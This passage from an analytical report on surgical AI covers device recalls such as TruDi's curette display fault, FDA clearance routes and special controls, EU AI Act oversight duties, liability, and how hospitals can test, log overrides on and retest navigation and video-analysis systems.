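The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) reports that version 2.3.1 of the software showed a particular curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place on the screen. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and warns that the error could lead to a leak of brain fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The recall covered 141 units, and Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

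An ordinary landmark check could easily miss this fault. If the surgeon touched the bridge of the nose with the registration probe, the icon would appear in the right place, because the error arose only with the curette. To catch it, the surgeon would have to repeat the check with each instrument.

The notice doesn't mention AI, and the curette fault probably doesn't explain the two strokes, since both followed balloon procedures. Acclarent's description of the AI features suggests that they could not move the icon, but a software update can introduce an error in a part of the program that nobody meant to change. If the release that added the AI introduced such an error, the plaintiffs would be right that the update made TruDi less safe, even if the machine learning worked correctly.

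Integra began another recall in October 2025, covering 1,198 units. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), certain versions of an instrument adapter may keep the system from meeting its accuracy specification when used with certain versions of the patient tracker. This looks like a mismatch between parts, but a surgeon would make the same complaint about a software fault.

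### What would settle the cause

To establish what happened in a particular operation, investigators would need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether TruSeg and TruPath were installed and switched on |
| Registration results and landmark checks | How well the scan fitted the patient at the start |
| Logs from the sensors and forehead tracker | Whether the tracker slipped or something disturbed the magnetic field |
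| Versions of the instrument, adapter and tracker | Whether a known fault applied |
| Labels, warnings and planned path | Whether the AI had marked the artery correctly |
| Recordings of the navigation screen and the camera | What the surgeon could see at the moment of injury |
| A scan after the operation | Where the injury was, compared with the icon |

Engineers could use the logs to replay the operation on the software from before and after the AI release. If both versions put the icon in the same wrong place, the update did not cause that error. If only the newer version misplaces it, something in the update caused the error, and the engineers could switch off the AI features to see whether it disappears.

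If the icon was in the right place throughout, the AI could still have contributed through a missing warning or a badly chosen path. The surgeon's account is important because a recording shows what was on the screen, but not whether the surgeon was looking at or relying on it. It would be best to take that account before the surgeon sees the logs.

Few hospitals could assemble all of this from a typical report to the FDA, because such reports often lack detail and the agency redacts some of them to protect trade secrets. If navigation systems automatically saved their logs and what was on the screen whenever a surgeon reported a problem, investigators could answer most of these questions without a lawsuit.

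### Recalls across AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined recalls among the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, according to MedTech Dive. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were associated with 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters describes as about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

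The 43% is the share of recalls that happened in a device's first year, not the share of devices that failed in that time. It also partly reflects how new many of the devices are. A device that had been on the market for only ten months when the researchers collected their data could only have had an early recall. The letter also includes a curve of how long devices went without a recall, which better accounts for differences in time on the market.

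The letter distinguishes between pairings of a recall with a device, unique recall numbers, and events that arose from a single issue, and the total depends on which of these is counted. The broadest count includes one fault several times if it affects several products. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

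A recall also doesn't mean that AI failed or that anyone was hurt. Integra's recall would be counted as a recall of an AI device, although it concerns adapters and trackers. In the 2023 recall, the remedy was a software update. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults may have more recalls than one that doesn't.

The letter also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) similarly found that, among 903 devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This makes the letter's finding more credible, but the two studies probably share many devices, and missing information doesn't always mean that nobody did a study. Ren and Caiani also estimated that the risk of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices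 with reports of incorrect use, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data don't rule out no difference.

Such studies can also miss devices. The FDA compiles its list of AI products by searching regulatory documents for terms related to AI, and says the list is incomplete. This kind of search could miss the third version of TruDi, because its summary describes labels and paths without mentioning machine learning.

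## What regulators and hospitals require

A company can sell surgical AI in the US without a trial showing that patients do better with it. The EU's AI Act will require manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but this requirement doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking themselves.

### Two routes to the US market

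Most manufacturers use the 510(k) route, showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The evidence usually comes from laboratory tests, though the FDA can ask for clinical data. Innolitics' *Dynamis Robotic Surgical System* summarises one such clearance, for a robot that helps surgeons place screws in the spine. The manufacturer tested accuracy, software and usability but presented no clinical data.

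De Novo classification is for products that carry low to moderate risk and have no equivalent on the market. The FDA decides what evidence would give reasonable assurance that this type of product is safe and effective, and sets these requirements as "special controls". Competitors can then use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with the first one, but they must meet the same special controls. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally involves clinical trials.

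### The TESSA decision

TESSA guides surgeons who are replacing a torn anterior cruciate ligament, one of the ligaments that stabilise the knee. The surgeon drills a tunnel into the thigh bone to anchor the new ligament, and a badly placed tunnel can leave the knee unstable. According to *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026), AI turns an MRI or CT scan into a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy, which the system overlays on live video from inside the joint. To keep the model aligned, the system tracks markers that the surgeon temporarily fixes in the joint.

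Smith+Nephew (2025) first submitted TESSA through the 510(k) route. It filed a De Novo request in August 2025, and the FDA granted it on 6 July 2026. The approved use is narrow: planning and guiding the thigh-bone tunnel in first-time reconstructions, in patients aged 18 or over. The main special controls address three risks:

| Risk | What manufacturers must provide |
|---|---|
| A malfunction puts tissue or instruments in the wrong place | Accuracy tests in a realistic model, such as a cadaver or animal, and tests of the markers, image quality and delay |
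| The software fails | Software testing and an analysis of possible hazards |
| The surgeon uses the system wrongly | Usability tests showing that surgeons can use it correctly by following the instructions |

The label must also state the system's accuracy and the conditions that could reduce it. The special controls don't require a study on patients, and the order doesn't mention AI. Smith+Nephew may have submitted patient data anyway, but a competitor could meet the controls without any.

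Cadavers are suitable for measuring where the drill went, because engineers can scan or dissect the knee afterwards. But cadaver tests are likely to miss rare errors. If none of 20 cadaver knees had a misplaced tunnel, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The neural network might also fail on unusual anatomy or on scans from an unfamiliar machine, and checking for this would take hundreds of varied scans. The FDA can ask for such tests as part of software validation, but the order doesn't specify how many scans to use.

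A surgeon can also meet the usability requirement by using a working system correctly, without ever being shown a model that is 4 millimetres out of place.

Eleven days later, the FDA granted another De Novo request, for software that shows hip surgeons the video from inside the joint on a headset. Its label must include an instruction for hospitals to keep an ordinary monitor as a backup, which TESSA's controls don't require. A backup monitor helps when the headset fails, but not when a system displays a convincing picture in the wrong place.

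The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request, yet both decisions came 318 days after the agency received the request. The FDA may have spent some of that time waiting for the companies to answer questions. It had also lost staff. In February 2025 it dismissed some recently hired employees, including device reviewers, and within days asked many of them to return. The following month, the US health department announced a cut of about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cut would not affect device reviewers, but gave no such assurance about the scientists and support staff reviewers rely on. Two decisions are too few to show whether the cuts slowed reviews.

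### Approving updates in advance

AI developers often want to retrain a program after it goes on sale. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. If the agency has already approved a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission. The plan also explains how the manufacturer will test each change and what could go wrong.

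Not every recent product has such a plan. The database entry for the ROSA Knee System, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in November 2025, lists none (FDA, 2025).

If a plan requires only that a retrained program's average Dice score not fall, a manufacturer could release a version that misses the stretch of artery nearest the surgeon's instrument. A better plan would also set limits for the most dangerous errors and for difficult cases.

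### Why surgical software rarely escapes regulation

US law doesn't treat some advice software as a medical device at all. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the FDA (2026) explained in guidance issued on 29 January:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or body sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
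3. It gives a health professional recommendations but does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses surgical video fails the first condition. The FDA counts identifying normal or abnormal structures in an image as analysis, so anatomy overlays and classifiers of the critical view of safety both fail. The blood-pressure index and the ablation software also fail, because they analyse continuous signals from the body. A program that used a pathologist's written diagnosis to list treatment options might qualify for the exemption, but it would lose it if it analysed the microscope image itself.

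The fourth condition is close to what this report calls contestability. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how the software works, which patients' data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag any of the current patient's data that are missing or unexpected.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the FDA considers it unlikely that a professional would have enough time to review the basis for its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), compares two programs for lung transplants. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates, from a patient's records, the risk of death in the months after the transplant. It still regulates one that predicts death during the operation from near real-time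 measurements.

The FDA is right that urgency makes advice harder to check. But failing this condition only means that the software counts as a device, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and effective. TESSA's special controls don't require it to let the surgeon review the basis for its guidance. A doctor with an afternoon to decide may therefore get a better explanation than a surgeon with ten seconds, although manufacturers of surgical systems could still follow the FDA's advice on explanations.

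There is now less guidance on clinical evidence. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's existing policies.

### What the EU will require

Two EU laws will apply to AI in medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation covers the device as a whole, and the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, the high-risk category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most AI devices do.

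The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
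- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by a year because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
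| 2 February 2025 | Duty to train staff about AI began; the 2026 amendment softened it |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment took effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already covers them |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for organisations that assess medical devices to apply for the power to assess AI as well |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 and the other high-risk duties apply to medical devices |

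Even the new date may be hard to meet. Team-NB, the association of the organisations that assess devices, expects that those organisations may be unable to apply for the new power until early 2027.

Older systems can also stay on sale without meeting the new duties. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from reassessing established products, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements. For example, a manufacturer that redesigned a confusing display in 2029 might then have to meet the whole AI Act.

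The Commission may also limit Article 14 itself where device law offers equivalent protection. Device law probably doesn't offer this for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. If they are right, device law has no matching duty that mentions automation bias by name.

A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would go further by moving medical devices to another section of the AI Act's list of products (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Most high-risk duties, including Article 14, don't apply directly to products in that section. Parliament had already suggested this move for the 2026 amendment, but the final compromise left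 it out.

### Does a stop button count as oversight?

A stop button helps to meet the last item in Article 14, and a manufacturer could argue that a warning in the manual meets the one on automation bias. Neither shows that a surgeon will catch an error. The chance of that depends on several steps:

share of errors stopped = share noticed × share of those acted on in time × share of attempts in which the control works

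Suppose surgeons notice 40% of a system's errors and react in time to 75% of those, and the button works 99% of the time. They will stop 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.99, or about 30%, of the errors. The button is the easiest part for manufacturers to test, but improving it would help least in this example. Even with a perfect button, surgeons would still stop only about 30% of the errors, whereas they would stop about 59% if they noticed 80% of them.

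Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act makes the manufacturer responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the organisation that uses the system. In surgery, a hospital's workload and staffing may therefore matter as much as the display. They also doubt that regulators could easily prove the bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows the correct, unbiased answer.

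Simulators avoid that difficulty, since researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. Each duty could then have a practical test:

| Duty | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits | The manual lists them | Surgeons can predict which cases the system will get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The manual contains a warning | Surgeons who see wrong advice make few more errors than surgeons who see none |
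| Interpret the output | Staff attended a course | Surgeons can explain what "92%" does and doesn't mean |
| Override the output | The display has an off switch | Surgeons reject most planted errors and little correct advice |
| Stop the system safely | The button works on a bench | A robot stopped halfway through a stitch does no harm, and the surgeon can take over |

Awareness alone may not improve clinicians' decisions. In the pituitary trust experiment, reliability labels on the screen did not clearly make clinicians more accurate. A warning they read in a manual months before the operation will probably have even less effect.

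Nobody has agreed what share of planted errors surgeons should catch, but manufacturers can publish the result without a pass mark, as they already do with accuracy. They could still reasonably object that surgeons may behave differently in a simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to the latest research on how people use AI, and that both manufacturers and users should be accountable. Planted-error tests would suit such a standard.

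### Who is liable

In *AI in the OR*, Congdon (2026) describes liability for surgical AI as unresolved and argues that the surgeon should probably remain the final decision-maker. Even then, the surgeon, manufacturer and hospital can all be liable for the same injury. In general, surgeons are liable if they fail to take reasonable care, and manufacturers are liable if their product is defective. A hospital may be liable for its staff, or for poor training and maintenance.

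If a surgeon follows wrong advice from an AI, a court would probably consider whether a careful surgeon would have noticed the error. That depends on what was on the screen, how much time the surgeon had and whether there was another way to check the advice.

A surgeon who rejects correct advice faces a different risk, because the system's log may contain the dismissed warning. The decision would be much easier to defend if an X-ray or Doppler reading had supported it. Without such a reading, some surgeons may follow advice they doubt because rejecting it seems harder to defend.

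In the US, a patient's ability to sue a device's maker also depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims over devices with premarket approval. Makers of 510(k) devices, which usually need less clinical evidence, are therefore easier to sue. But the patient still has to prove that a defect caused the injury, which is difficult when the manufacturer holds most of the data, as in the TruDi lawsuits.

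The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help with this. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### Expectations and reality in hospitals

Even a product cleared by regulators can disappoint the hospital that buys it. *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Maikhuri, 2026) summarises a study of the Operating Room Black Box, which records operations, flags cases for review and scores how well teams follow safety checklists. For the study, Thornton and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led the system's introduction at three large academic centres.

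About 57% of the surgeons were neutral about the system, 37% were positive and 7% were negative. Interviewees were disappointed that the AI needed much more training before it was usable, that getting data on a case was slow, that the system had limited ability to predict complications, and that it led to little published research. Courtney Balentine, one of the researchers, said in HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR* that misunderstandings often persisted even where hospital leaders had invested heavily in explaining the system.

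The black box mainly supports review after an operation, so these interviews don't show how surgeons respond to live advice. They suggest that a hospital should write down what it expects from a system before buying it. An expectation such as fewer complications might take years to measure, but staff could check within weeks whether the system gives a usable result in nine out of ten operations.

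Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues asked staff and patients what they would need from GoNoGoNet, the program that marks safe and dangerous zones in gallbladder surgery (*The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*). They report 22 staff and eight patients in the abstract, but 20 and six in the results section.

Surgeons wanted training to cover which data the developers had used and how they had validated the program. Nurses, who expected to set up the equipment, wanted to practise outside the operating theatre and have a short troubleshooting sheet. Several participants worried about overreliance, and one surgeon asked whether the display might leave a user "falsely reassured" just before a bile duct injury. Participants disagreed about whether AI would protect them in court or expose them to liability.

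Lia and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist for use before, during and after a system's introduction. The checklist is a useful starting point, but the participants had watched demonstrations of the program rather than operated with it. Nobody has shown that hospitals using the checklist have fewer problems. The team includes Amin Madani, who led GoNoGoNet's development.

The training they describe could include practice with wrong outputs. Surgeons who have seen a program colour the wrong duct green will know better what to look for than those who have only seen it work.

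### Testing a system locally

A hospital can run a system silently on its own patients before surgeons see its advice. For a program that confirms the critical view of safety, the most important cases are those where the view is incomplete. To show with 95% confidence that the program wrongly confirms fewer than 10% of these, the hospital needs 29 such cases without an error, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the view is incomplete in 26% of operations, as in Tel Aviv, the hospital would need to review about 112 operations to find 29 such cases.

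The software in the Tel Aviv study gave a false all-clear in 10 of 72 incomplete cases, so it would have about a 1% chance of passing the test. But a better program, with a true error rate of 5%, would still fail more than three times in four. With 46 incomplete cases, the hospital could allow one error, which is fairer but takes longer.

A small hospital may not have enough patients or experts to test a program on its own. Maikhuri suggests that hospitals with fewer resources choose proven, ready-made programs and spend their money on technical support. Several hospitals could also share a test, though each would still need to check the program with its own cameras and instruments.

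### Logging overrides and checking updates

Once the system is in use, counting overrides isn't enough. In this invented example, two hospitals each receive 200 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong, and their surgeons override 20:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong advice followed | 2 | 18 |
| Correct advice overridden | 2 | 18 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

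Two hospitals can have identical override rates even if oversight works well at one and hardly at all at the other. To find out whether its oversight works, a hospital has to record the advice, the surgeon's decision and the reason for it, then check later whether the advice and the decision were correct. For tumour samples, it can usually check them against the final laboratory diagnosis. For surgical video, independent experts could review every override and a random sample of the advice that surgeons followed. They would need that sample to find errors nobody noticed.

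Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is too short for many injury claims. One of the TruDi patients, who had an operation in 2022, was still seeking evidence in court in 2024.

A hospital should retest the system after each update, even if the manufacturer reports better accuracy. Suppose the old version got 10 of the hospital's 100 saved cases wrong and the new one gets eight wrong, but the old version got six of those eight right. The new version is more accurate, but it makes six errors that surgeons have not learned to expect. The hospital should review those six cases before switching versions, and tell surgeons about them if it switches. After updating a navigation system, staff should also repeat the landmark check with every instrument, because of faults like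 the one with TruDi's curette.
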